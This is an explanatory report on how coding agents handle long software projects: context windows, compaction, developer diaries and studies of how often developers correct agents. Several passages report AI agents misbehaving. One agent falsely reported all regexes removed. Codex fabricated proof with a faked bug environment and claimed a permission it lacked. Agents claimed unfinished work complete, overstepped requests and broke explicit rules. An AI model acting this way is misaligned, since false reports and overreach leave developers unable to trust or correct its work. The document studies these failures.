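# Forgetting, overcomplication and repeated correction when language models work on long software projects

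## How does a language model keep track of a software project?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit the files of a software project and run commands on a computer. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers now build whole applications with such agents over dozens or hundreds of messages, and many report the same faults. The agent goes against their earlier decisions, makes simple requests complicated, and needs the same correction again and again.

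Developers tend to call this forgetting. That is sometimes about right, but in other cases the decision was in the model's input the whole time. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what the model receives each time it runs.

### Two rules from turn 3

Suppose a developer is building a small Python web application, backed by a database, that lets bands book rehearsal rooms. In turn 3 the developer writes, "Store all times in UTC, and don't add any new libraries." UTC, or Coordinated Universal Time, is the world's reference clock. It has no summer time, so times stored in UTC stay unambiguous even on the night the clocks go back, when 2:30 can occur twice in local time. The rule about libraries is also common, because each outside library is one more thing to update and trust.

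In this report, a turn is one message from the developer and everything the agent does in reply. A session is a series of turns that share one conversation history.

In turn 40 the developer writes, "Record the time when someone cancels a booking." The agent adds a database column, writes the code and runs the tests, which pass. But the new code stores the value of `arrow.now()`, which breaks both rules. Arrow is an outside date library that the project did not have before, and `arrow.now()` gives the local time of the machine running the program. Python's own `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, which the project already uses in a dozen places, would have followed both rules.

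### What the model has to work with

The model itself does not change between turn 1 and turn 40. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not alter them. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they retain nothing from one request to the next, so the agent has to rebuild and resend whatever the model will need with each request. The model therefore has no information specific to the rehearsal rooms except what is in its input.

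The harness is the software that assembles this input, runs the agent's tools and manages the conversation history. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses. It defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Harnesses vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-agent, a research tool, has about 100 lines of Python, while Codex had about 1.1 million lines of Rust in July 2026. Most of the code in the large harnesses is for safety, the user interface and extensions, and large and small harnesses do much the same basic job.

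Models process text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can use in one call. This limit covers both the input and the output (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative token counts for a short Claude Code session in which a developer asks for a fix to a login bug. Before the developer types anything, the input already holds about 7,850 tokens. More than half of these are the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness's makers wrote for the model. Another 1,800 are the project's instruction file, which holds standing rules that the harness gives the agent. (Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md; many other agents use AGENTS.md, which Claude Code can also read in its place.) The developer's request is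 45 tokens. The agent then reads four source files, 6,900 tokens in all, searches the code, makes two edits and runs the tests. By the end of that turn, the total is about 19,700 tokens.

The developer sees very little of the model's input. A file of 2,400 tokens appears on the screen as one line with the file's name. The session looks to the developer like a conversation with some activity between messages, but the developer's words make up about 0.25% of the model's input.

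### Turn 40, step by step

When the developer submits the request about cancellations, the harness sends it to the model along with other text. According to Bolin, Codex sends the definitions of the available tools, base instructions, a message about permissions, the contents of any instruction files, the current folder, then the conversation history, and finally the new request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. If nothing has removed the turn-3 message, it is still in this list as a user message, followed by the code and test output of 36 turns.

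OpenAI's server converts the list into tokens, and the model generates its output one token at a time. That output may be a message to the developer, which ends the turn. More often, early in a turn, it is a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as running `cat bookings.py` to print the booking code. The model cannot open a file itself, so the harness runs the command, adds both the call and its result to the end of the list, and sends the whole list again.

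As of January 2026, Codex resent everything each time, although OpenAI's interface has an option for referring back to a stored response. Bolin explains that this was partly for simplicity and partly for the sake of customers who do not let OpenAI keep their data. The server can still reuse most of its earlier computation, because each new list begins with an exact copy of the last one.

After two or three rounds, the model has the relevant code in its input and outputs an edit, which is also only text. In Claude Code, an edit consists of a passage from the existing file and its replacement. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the harness replaces the passage only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Codex uses its own patch format. Once the harness has changed the file, the model outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and appends the result. The model then writes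 a closing message, such as "Bookings now have a cancellation time," and control returns to the developer.

The loop is short. It takes 18 lines of Python in Ark, a small agent that Valente built for teaching and research. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared 13 open-source agents. Seven use a plain loop of this kind as their main control structure, and the others range from fixed pipelines to tree searches over many candidate fixes.

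The meaning of "turn" varies between sources. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* counts each round trip between model and tools as a separate turn, so turn 40 of the booking project would be five or six turns by that definition. OpenAI counts turns in Codex the way this example does.

Turn 40 includes five or six model calls, and the one that matters for the developer's two rules is the one in which the model outputs `arrow.now()`. The turn-3 decision can influence that expression only if it is in the input of that call. No later step in the loop compares the edit with the decision, unless the developer has set up a test for it or a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point.

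### Where the decision would have to appear

| Part of the input | How it gets there | Could it hold the turn-3 decision at turn 40? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | The harness sends them with every request | No, they are the same for every project |
| Instruction file | The harness loads it when the session starts | Only if someone wrote the decision into it |
| Notes the agent saved for itself | The harness loads them when the session starts | Only if the agent saved the decision |
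| Conversation history | The harness adds every message, tool call and result | Yes, word for word, if the session is the same and the history is intact |
| Summary of older history | A model writes it when the window runs short | If the summary kept it |
| Files and command output | The agent reads them during its work | In part, through the existing code |

In the last row, only one half of the decision leaves evidence in the code. By turn 40 the project contains a dozen uses of `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`, and an agent that opens the booking code has those examples in its input even if the developer's message is no longer there. They are a strong hint about which call to use, though not a rule. The ban on new libraries leaves no such evidence. A short list of dependencies looks the same whether the developer insisted on it or never needed more, so a decision like this exists only in the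 developer's message.

Harnesses handle the conversation history in different ways. Mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and relies on the window being large enough. Ark resends only the four most recent steps, plus a list of the files it has read and the searches it has made, so it keeps the name of a file it read five steps ago but not the contents. Most production systems let the history grow and then use compaction, which replaces older history with a summary to free room in the window. Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined do this automatically when the token count crosses a threshold.

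With the tools of 2026, the booking project's turn-3 message could realistically have been summarized by turn 40 or still be there word for word. The first turn of Anthropic's sample session added about 11,800 tokens. If every turn added as much, that session's 200,000-token window would be full in turn 17, and the message would have been summarized long before the developer asked about cancellations. But Anthropic's *Context window* lists several current Claude models with a million-token window, which would last past turn 80 at the same pace. In turn 40, the original message could still be there among roughly 470,000 tokens of other material. We can't predict a particular session from this rough estimate, because turns vary a great deal in length and harnesses can compact well before the window is full. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, does so at half the model's limit.

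A summary may leave out the decision. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. One reason is that the agent has to finish the summary before the later request arrives, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. At turn 17, the agent doesn't yet know that the summary will be needed to answer a question about cancellation times. A new session begins without any of the earlier conversation.

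Several of the items in the table are called "memory" in product descriptions and everyday talk. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that people use the word for conversation history and instruction files, among other things, and cautions that these solve different problems and fail in different ways. Saying that an agent "has memory" therefore does very little to show whether a given decision will be in the input when the model needs it.

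### Absent from the input, or present and not followed

There are two quite different routes to `arrow.now()`.

A model can write a line that breaks an earlier decision because the decision is no longer in its input. The developer may have started a new session, or the harness may have compacted the history into a summary that left out the rules. The model then has only the existing code and its general habits from training to go on. Many ordinary programs store local times and import date libraries, so the model may do the same even if the developer had ruled both out.

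In the other case, the input to that call includes the sentence "Store all times in UTC, and don't add any new libraries", but the model still outputs `arrow.now()`. "Forgetting" is a poor word for this because nothing is missing from the input, so supplying the text again would not restore anything.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* treats these as separate problems, with one troubleshooting entry for an instruction file that Claude does not follow and another for instructions that seem to vanish after compaction. For the first problem, Anthropic tells developers to check that the file has loaded, but adds that Claude is still not guaranteed to follow it strictly, because the harness passes the file to the model as context and does not enforce it. For the second, Anthropic explains that the harness reloads the project's main instruction file after compaction, so an instruction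 that disappeared was either only in the conversation or in a more specialised rule file that the harness has not reloaded yet.

A summary might also preserve the developer's rules only in part. It might include "timestamps are in UTC" but omit the ban on libraries. A single expression could then break one rule that was in the model's input and one that was not. Or the summary might keep the UTC rule only as a description of the existing code, without indicating that the developer meant it to apply to future work.

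The developer cannot tell which of these happened from the agent's reply to a correction. In turn 41 the developer writes "We agreed on UTC and no new libraries," and the agent apologises, confirms the agreement and repairs the line. The developer's message put both rules back into the input, so the apology would read the same whether or not they had been there a turn earlier.

The session record is better evidence. Claude Code displays a notice when it compacts a conversation, can list the instruction files it has loaded, and saves every message and tool result to a text file on the developer's machine. If turns 3 and 40 belong to the same session and no compaction happened between them, the decision was almost certainly in the input. This is harder to check in Codex after a compaction, because part of what replaces the old history is encrypted and the developer can't read it. Few people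 go through logs over one wrong timestamp. Either way, the developer is left with a local time in the database and a library that turn 3 had ruled out.

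## What do developers report from long projects?

In February 2026 a computer scientist at New York University published *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, an online diary of working with agents for at least 15 hours a day. The project was a Python program that parses code in a special-purpose language and analyses it without running it. The diarist mainly used Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.5, and occasionally Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The diarist reports the usual complaints of forgetting, overcomplication and repeated correction, and estimates that the job would have taken about a month without agents.

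Three other accounts are about as detailed. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, posted notes in January 2026 after a few weeks of heavy work with Claude, and the X account God of Prompt reposted them in full. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue no. 42796 in Claude Code's public repository, with an analysis of 6,852 session files. In June, Dan Luu (2026) looked back on heavy use since the previous November in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*.

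### Broken rules

The NYU diarist began each module by writing a CLAUDE.md file that listed the objectives, things not to do and where to find useful test inputs. The agents did not always read the file. When they did, they seemed to forget it quickly and did not reread it unless reminded. The diarist therefore repeated the relevant parts in the chat, and suspected that the length of the task was the cause of the problem.

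Either of the two explanations for `arrow.now()` could apply here. Claude Code loads a project's main instruction file automatically, but a file in a module's own folder may not be in the input until the agent starts working there. Codex looks for AGENTS.md, so in the Codex sessions a CLAUDE.md file may have been treated as an ordinary document. The diarist doesn't mention where the files were, and admits to not trying very hard to put one at every level of the project.

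The diarist also often had the agents compare the program's inputs with its outputs, each pair hundreds of lines long. They were very good at this, sometimes making about 100 tool calls for a single comparison. But when there were many pairs, Claude Code would inspect one or two carefully and then compare the rest with a script. Codex would write that it was running out of time, even with plenty of room left in its context window. The loss of early history is an unlikely explanation, because the request was recent and the window was not full. The diarist recommends giving the agents about five pairs per conversation.

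Laurenzo complained that Claude had begun to ignore instructions, directly contradict requests, and claim to have finished work that it had not, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* (2026). The analysis behind the issue used a collaborator's logs, and Ben Vanik (2026) posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text. Vanik's CLAUDE.md had more than 5,000 words of conventions, including ones for naming, error handling and comments. In the later weeks the agent used abbreviated names like `buf` and `cnt` despite an explicit rule, left behind comments about code it had removed, and wrote phrases the file banned, such as "Phase 2".

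The log report attributes this to the model not applying rules that were in its input. That is plausible, because the main instruction file is back in the input after every compaction. However, the report gives no counts for these violations, though it does for almost everything else, so it is unclear how often `buf` came back.

Karpathy's notes also report that the faults persisted after "a few simple attempts" to correct them with CLAUDE.md. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani (2026) writes that the same faults persist despite system prompts, instruction files and plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything. Osmani's list of faults is largely Karpathy's, so it shouldn't count as a fully independent report.

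### Too much code

Karpathy's best-known example is an agent that writes 1,000 lines of inefficient, brittle code. When the developer asks whether something simpler would do, the agent agrees and immediately cuts it to 100 lines. This is over-engineering, which means adding functions, layers or checks that the request does not need. It has little to do with forgetting, because no earlier decision had called for the short version. The model was evidently able to write that version, since one question was enough to get it.

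In Karpathy's experience, the models' most common mistakes were wrong assumptions. They guess what the developer wants and carry on, seldom asking for clarification or pointing out an inconsistency. Osmani adds that the developer may not notice such a misunderstanding until five pull requests later, when much of the design depends on it. (A pull request is a set of changes submitted for review.) Karpathy also saw agents change or delete comments and code unrelated to the task. Changing more existing code than the request needs is called over-editing.

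An agent that doesn't ask questions may be following instructions from someone other than the developer. *Proceed Without Asking* complains that Claude Code over-interprets prompts. When the developer who wrote it looked for the reason, the agent produced a paragraph, apparently from its system prompt. According to this paragraph, the user is not watching and cannot answer questions, so the agent should go ahead with any reversible action that follows from the request. The developer was there and able to answer. If the harness really sends this paragraph, the agent followed its instruction very well, but the instruction was wrong for this developer. The developer only inferred that it caused the over-interpretation.

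Vanik, by contrast, wanted agents to keep working without stopping to ask. One of his remedies was a hook that searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "should I continue?" and, if it found one, sent the agent back to work with the order not to ask. Vanik would have treated a question in the middle of a task as a failure, while Karpathy might have welcomed it, so anyone counting agents' faults has to deal with this sort of disagreement.

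The NYU diarist complained mainly that the agent changed too little, which also seems at first like the opposite of Karpathy's complaint. The agent looked for the smallest patch that would pass the current tests and did not reconsider the design. Many of these patches were regular expressions (regexes), patterns for matching text. A regex works well for filtering out a language's reserved words, but it can't reliably determine whether a word is the name of a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agent recognised that its regexes were insufficient and added rules of thumb, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When the diarist asked for the root cause of a bug, the agent could sometimes find it, but then often said that a proper fix would be a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest one.

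Small patches can still add up to a lot of code. The diarist warns that one can easily end up with 2,000 lines of Python that mostly duplicate what other code in the project already does, and blames the agents' reluctance to read larger parts of the project. A function in a file the agent has never opened is missing from its input, as is a decision that a summary left out. But the function was never in the agent's history, and the agent could have found it at any time by searching.

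The diarist did not attribute the problem to a lack of ability, since the agents efficiently carried out a better design once the diarist had sketched it at a high level.

### The same correction again

The regexes led to the diary's clearest case of repeated correction. The diarist told the agent to remove all of them. It removed some and reported that they were all gone. When the diarist later asked why it had not mentioned the rest, it gave what the diarist calls "some random reason". From then on, the diarist stopped the agent as soon as a regex appeared on the screen. The instruction was short, recent and easy to check, since a text search for Python's regex functions would have found most of the remaining ones. The false report of success made a second correction necessary, because a developer who believes such a report has no reason to look again.

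Luu had a stranger experience in 2025 with Codex and GPT-5.0 or 5.1. Luu asked it to find the commit, or saved change, that had introduced a user interface bug between two given dates. Codex named a commit from after the second date. When Luu rejected it, Codex offered one or two more obviously wrong commits, then a plausible one. Luu asked for proof, and Codex reported that it had written a test and confirmed the answer. Luu then asked for a video of the whole application. Codex falsely replied that it did not have permission and made a video in a test browser instead. In the video, the feature worked before the commit and failed after it. Still suspicious, Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to produce a fake bug.

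The request that Codex was answering included the range of dates, so its first answer can't be a case of forgetting. The later corrections made each answer more convincing than the last, but none was right.

Some corrections have to be repeated because nobody recorded them. The NYU diarist's agents ran many tests but did not save them unless told to. The diarist often showed them failures, sometimes several at once, that would have made ideal tests to rerun after every later change. Without such tests, an old bug can return unnoticed. The agents also tended not to save the code behind their data analyses, so the resulting tables were difficult to check. In these cases the information really is lost, and the diarist's remedy was to ask the agents to keep a record.

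Other developers have responded by adding rules or repeating them more often. Stan Angeloff, who posted Laurenzo's issue to Hacker News, had been adding more and more rules since about mid-March 2026, and described the CLAUDE.md files as "exploding". In *Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a developer describes a hook that periodically orders Claude to reread a set of instructions, to test whether this improves compliance.

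### Developers with few complaints

Some developers report a different experience. On 26 January, bigwheels (2026) started a Hacker News thread about Karpathy's notes. In it, the programmer Simon Willison described code that an agent had written under instructions from a phone on a train. He had looked closely enough to rule out architectural mistakes and "would have been happy to write" the code by hand. Another commenter found that code quality had risen because the agent made improvements that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. A third preferred to give even small jobs to Claude Code because they usually belonged to a longer piece of work, and the agent then had a better understanding of the whole.

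Osmani quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that he had not edited code by hand for more than two months. Cherny had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude with Opus 4.5. He has an interest in the product's success and is probably unusually good at using it.

Most of the critics are also enthusiasts, so satisfaction with an agent is poor evidence that it doesn't have these faults. Karpathy went from about 20% agent coding in November 2025 to 80% in December, and called the result a huge net improvement despite all the faults. Luu responded to the faked video by using agents more and more. In June 2026, in a comment on Claude Fable 5 that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy wrote of working software coming "out on a tap". That remark is about the demand for software and leaves open whether the bloated code had gone away.

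### How much weight the accounts can bear

A single well-documented case can establish that a failure is possible, and a good first-hand account also gives the order of events, which surveys and error rates usually leave out. Luu's account shows that a 2025 model could fabricate proof when asked for it, which Luu confirmed by running the program. The NYU diary shows agents stopping partway through a task with space left in the context window.

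These accounts can't establish how often the problems occur. Developers choose whether to write them, and one whose two weeks went smoothly has less reason to write a diary. Developers can also report only the faults they notice. The diarist found it difficult to catch everything even while monitoring each piece of code. Osmani merged a feature from Claude after skimming it, and three days later could not explain how it worked. The accounts may therefore overstate or understate the problem, and only measurements across many users can show which.

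These reports also go out of date quickly. The most detailed complaints are about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Luu's comments on the models of June 2026 are narrower and mainly concern fuzzing (testing a program with large numbers of random inputs). A model asked to write a fuzzer would find real bugs within minutes, but its fuzzer would miss basic things that even a hasty human would cover. If Luu described ways to vary the inputs and told the model to combine them, it did not do so sensibly. Better instructions could fix this, but the user had to provide the insight.

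Most accounts have no comparison either. The diarist's month without agents is a guess about a month that never took place. Vanik's logs are the exception, since they cover a period that Vanik considered good and a period that Vanik considered bad:

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
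| Interruptions by the developer, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait"), per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

By the last week of March, the rate of interruptions had reached 11.4. These changes fit the complaints about duplicated code and broken conventions, because an agent that hasn't read a file can't reuse its code or follow its conventions.

The evidence is limited because all 6,852 session files come from one developer and the good period covers only two weeks. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* (2026) treats the analysis as the company's, but the only evidence about the rest of the team is Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer had similar experiences. Claude deleted Vanik's January logs, which held most of his work. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first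 period and about 15,000 in the third, and the first period's interruption rate implies roughly 15 interruptions in total. Even with so small a baseline, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Vanik also began running more sessions at once. He ran one to three at a time in February and ten or more, spread across ten projects, in early March. That could account for some of the extra interruptions in March, but not for the drop in reading, which had mostly happened by the third week of February.

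Some of the report's other numbers are also unreliable. Its most quoted figure is that Vanik's hook fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the zero may only mean that the hook did not exist yet, because Vanik added each phrase to it after a particular incident and the report describes it as unnecessary in the good period. The counts by category add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, not 173. The report also lists 5,608 prompts from Vanik in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a prompt normally takes at least one request, and it uses the 1,498 to calculate an eighty-fold increase. It counts three positive words for every negative one in Vanik's prompts from the bad period, even though Vanik calls that month "a complete and utter loss".

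The report's explanation for the decline in quality is weaker than its measurements. Claude models can produce "thinking", text in which the model works through a problem before it acts, and in early March Anthropic began to hide this text from session logs. The report's summary claims that this change "correlates precisely" with the decline, but its own weekly figures contradict that. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, before the first hidden thinking appeared on 5 March. The report also argues that the thinking had already become much shorter by late February, an estimate based on a data field attached to each block of thinking.

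Cherny replied that the setting hid the thinking without reducing it, and that the lack of thinking in the stored transcripts had probably distorted the analysis. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), Cherny pointed to two other changes. From 9 February the model itself set the length of its thinking, and from 3 March the default effort setting was medium instead of high. Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had removed the problem in the team's tests.

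Later in April, Anthropic traced the spring complaints to three faults in its product, one of which had made Claude forgetful and repetitive. But an update introduced that fault on 26 March (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*), after most of the decline in Vanik's figures.

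## How often do developers have to correct coding agents?

Two studies have counted corrections in complete session records that developers published. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers using Claude Code interrupt the agent or object to its work on 50.2% of prompts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.051 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, or about one in twenty turns. Most of those sessions came from an early release of the SWE-chat dataset, so the studies cover much the same developers and differ mainly in what they count.

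### One prompt in two

The SWE-chat data come from Entire, an open-source tool that saves a log of each agent session in the project's repository and links it to the developer's commits. Stanford researchers search GitHub for public repositories that contain these logs. The September 2026 version of the dataset has almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 prompts from 707 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the figures for interruptions and objections cover only those sessions.

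Pushback is a developer's message that corrects or rejects the agent's work, or reports that it failed. In the Stanford rubric, "you changed the wrong file" is a correction, "undo that" is a rejection and "it's still crashing" is a failure report. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the preceding conversation to classify each prompt as one of these three types or as "non-pushback". It classified 45.7% of prompts as pushback. Developers interrupted the agent while it was working on another 4.5%.

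In one published example, a developer asked an agent to change a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and resent the request word for word. In another example, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

Some interruptions are less alarming because the developer is rejecting a plan before any code has changed, which is what plans are for. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

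Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. That fits Karpathy's complaint that models guess instead of asking, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether it is too low. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, and many requests need no clarification. Across the dataset, agents asked more often when writing or restructuring code (6.8% of turns) than when explaining or testing it (2.7%).

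The 45.7% needs some caution because the rubric also counts changes of mind as corrections. "On second thought, skip the tests" counts even if the agent had done exactly what the developer first asked. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the second study's team, found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine it as they go. Some of the pushback in SWE-chat is probably this kind of refinement, but complete changes of goal are unlikely to explain much of it. Another model labelled the developer a "mind changer" in only 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the rest.

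Qwen's labels are also imperfect. On 100 prompts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, Qwen correctly identified whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. The two researchers had agreed on 94.4% of a slightly smaller set. If all of Qwen's errors went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the true share is probably closer to the middle of that range, but "half of all prompts" is a rough estimate.

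The rate of pushback also depends on the type of work. It was 74% for prompts about user interfaces, perhaps because a developer can see at a glance that a button is in the wrong place.

### Frequent corrections, mostly successful sessions

Despite this pushback, 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions received a success rating of at least 50 out of 100 from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Humans also rated 100 sessions, and 88 of those scored at least 50.

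Under the rubric, a score from 50 to 69 means that the agent made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or produced a known defect. The developer may also have had to redirect it more than once on the same point. A session could therefore include a forgotten decision and a repeated correction and still count among the 87.5%.

The sample also over-represents successful sessions. Entire publishes a session's log only if the developer commits something, so a developer who discards all the work usually leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the mean rating of 73.2 would fall to 65.9 if these missing sessions made up 10% of the total and each deserved a zero, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

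The share of code that was kept is easier to measure, since it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. In the sessions that the researchers could match clearly to commits, a little under half of the total, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote survived into commits. Most of the rest was code that the developer chose not to keep. In a manual check of 100 such deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. A deleted line was not necessarily a mistake, because the developer may have preferred another approach after seeing a working draft.

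In the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, only 44.3% of agent-written code survived. Better models may explain part of the increase since then. But the number of repositories also grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the two releases cover rather different groups of users.

### What the corrections are about

To find out what developers were objecting to, Tang and colleagues combined 5,785 sessions from the early SWE-chat release with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories to text files. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 12,200 took place in an integrated development environment (IDE) such as Cursor, a code editor with the agent in a side panel. The rest took place on the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

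The analysis had three stages, all of which used GPT-5.4. First, the model read each whole session and recorded every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. It had to support each record with quotations and include only episodes in which the developer visibly objected. The researchers kept every developer message in full but shortened long agent turns to between 500 and 5,000 characters.

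This first pass produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. The model had sometimes flagged behaviour that the developer did not seem to mind. It had also flagged agents for not doing things, such as editing a file, that might have happened outside the visible log. In the second stage, GPT-5.4 checked each record against its quotations and rejected nearly half, leaving 16,118 episodes. It then labelled each episode by symptom, cause, damage and resolution.

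Two human experts reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 sessions in full to see how much the model had missed, and rated its completeness 1.77 on average, where 2 means it missed nothing valid. The model's labels were less reliable, matching the experts' on 100 episodes 84% of the time for symptoms and 72% for causes.

An episode can have more than one label, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

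| Symptom | All episodes | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or a bug | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did work nobody asked for (scope overreach) | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
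| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

| Cause | All episodes | IDE | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Unknown | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified request | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Acted before looking at the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Chose to exceed the request | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Context loss | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
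| Default habit overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

A constraint is an explicit rule from the developer about what to do, how to do it or what to leave alone. Broken constraints are the largest group by a wide margin, and some resemble the complaints in the NYU diary. One developer asked the agent to allow empty values in a single database column and got a full migration workflow. Others told the agent to mark tasks as done only after they had approved them, but it marked them without approval even after repeated pushback.

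Overcomplication is not a separate category. An over-engineered solution to a vague request counts as misreading the developer, while one that ignores a request for minimal code counts as breaking a constraint. The 10.20% for scope overreach therefore includes only some cases of overcomplication. In a typical case, an agent misread a developer who asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and made the slides narrower, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

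The causes are harder to interpret. The 4.30% figure for context loss is not good evidence that forgetting is rare. The model that chose the labels had only the record and its quotations, so it could not determine whether a harness had compacted the history or whether the developer's rule was still in the agent's input. The codebook also applies the label whenever the output conflicts with something established earlier, whether the agent had lost that information or had it and did not use it.

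"Instruction-following failure" is a residual category, used when the agent did not follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause seems to fit. It accounts for nearly three quarters of the broken constraints, but the label comes close to restating the symptom. If the `arrow.now()` example from the rehearsal-room project were in this dataset, its record would include the rule from turn 3 and the developer's objection from turn 41. One reader might reasonably call that context loss and another an instruction-following failure. The two human experts agreed on causes only 65% of the time, so we can't tell from the split between these two categories how much of the trouble comes from memory.

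### Why the two rates are so far apart

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, whereas roughly 46 of every 100 prompts in SWE-chat contained pushback.

The filter explains part of the difference. It removed 46.6% of the command-line records, and without it the command-line rate would have been nearly 10 per 100, still about a fifth of the SWE-chat rate. Labelling errors can't explain the rest, because the lowest SWE-chat rate consistent with Qwen's accuracy test is 25 per 100.

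A more important reason is that an episode may cover several prompts. A developer who asks for the same fix four times has pushed back four times, but the second study would normally count this as one episode, because its extraction prompt allows separate episodes only for different rules, defects or corrections. The frequent repetition that developers complain about therefore raises the SWE-chat rate much more than the second study's rate.

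The standard of evidence is also higher. GPT-5.4 was told to record only what "materially impeded the developer's progress" and to prefer a short list of well-supported episodes. Each episode also had to show the agent departing from an instruction or a visible intention, so a developer thinking of something better would not count. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which turns recorded sessions into tests for new agents, likewise looks for an action by the agent that the user corrected, objected to or reverted.

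A smaller study falls between the two. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) covers one project, with 317 developer messages over about ten weeks. Of these messages, 33.8% requested fixes, but only 18.0% corrected a mistake by the agent. About 1% involved an error by the user.

The 18% figure might be the most natural answer to how often developers have to correct an agent, but it comes from one project. SWE-chat better indicates how often a developer's next message will object in some way, and the 5% figure is closer to how often separate, well-documented problems occur.

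The same difficulty affects estimates of how often agents misreport their own work. In the second study, they did so in 22.58% of episodes, or about 3,600 times in 20,574 sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis by the research group Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The higher figure includes any false claim that a feature works, even if the agent had merely failed to test it. In one such case, a developer asked for a full check of a task and the agent reported that all ten parts were complete. The developer replied with a database error about a missing column.

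Broken constraints make up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in an IDE, but they happen less often per turn. Episodes of all kinds are less frequent on the command line, at 0.051 per turn against 0.132 in an IDE. Multiplying rate by share gives about 2.5 broken constraints per 100 turns on the command line and 4.3 in an IDE. The settings also differ in their agents and tasks, so this doesn't show that moving to the command line would help.

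### Who fixes the problem, and does it come back?

Tang and colleagues report that 91.49% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended only after the developer pushed back. The percentage is high partly because an episode entered the dataset only if the developer had objected at some point. The dataset leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and corrected before the developer wrote anything, such as a wrong file path. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents almost never fix their own mistakes.

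It also covers only the 9.33% of episodes (1,504) that had a visible resolution. Some of the other 90.67% may also have been fixed, because the labelling model had to choose "unknown" unless the quoted turns clearly indicated a fix, and developers often go on to the next request without confirming that the last one worked.

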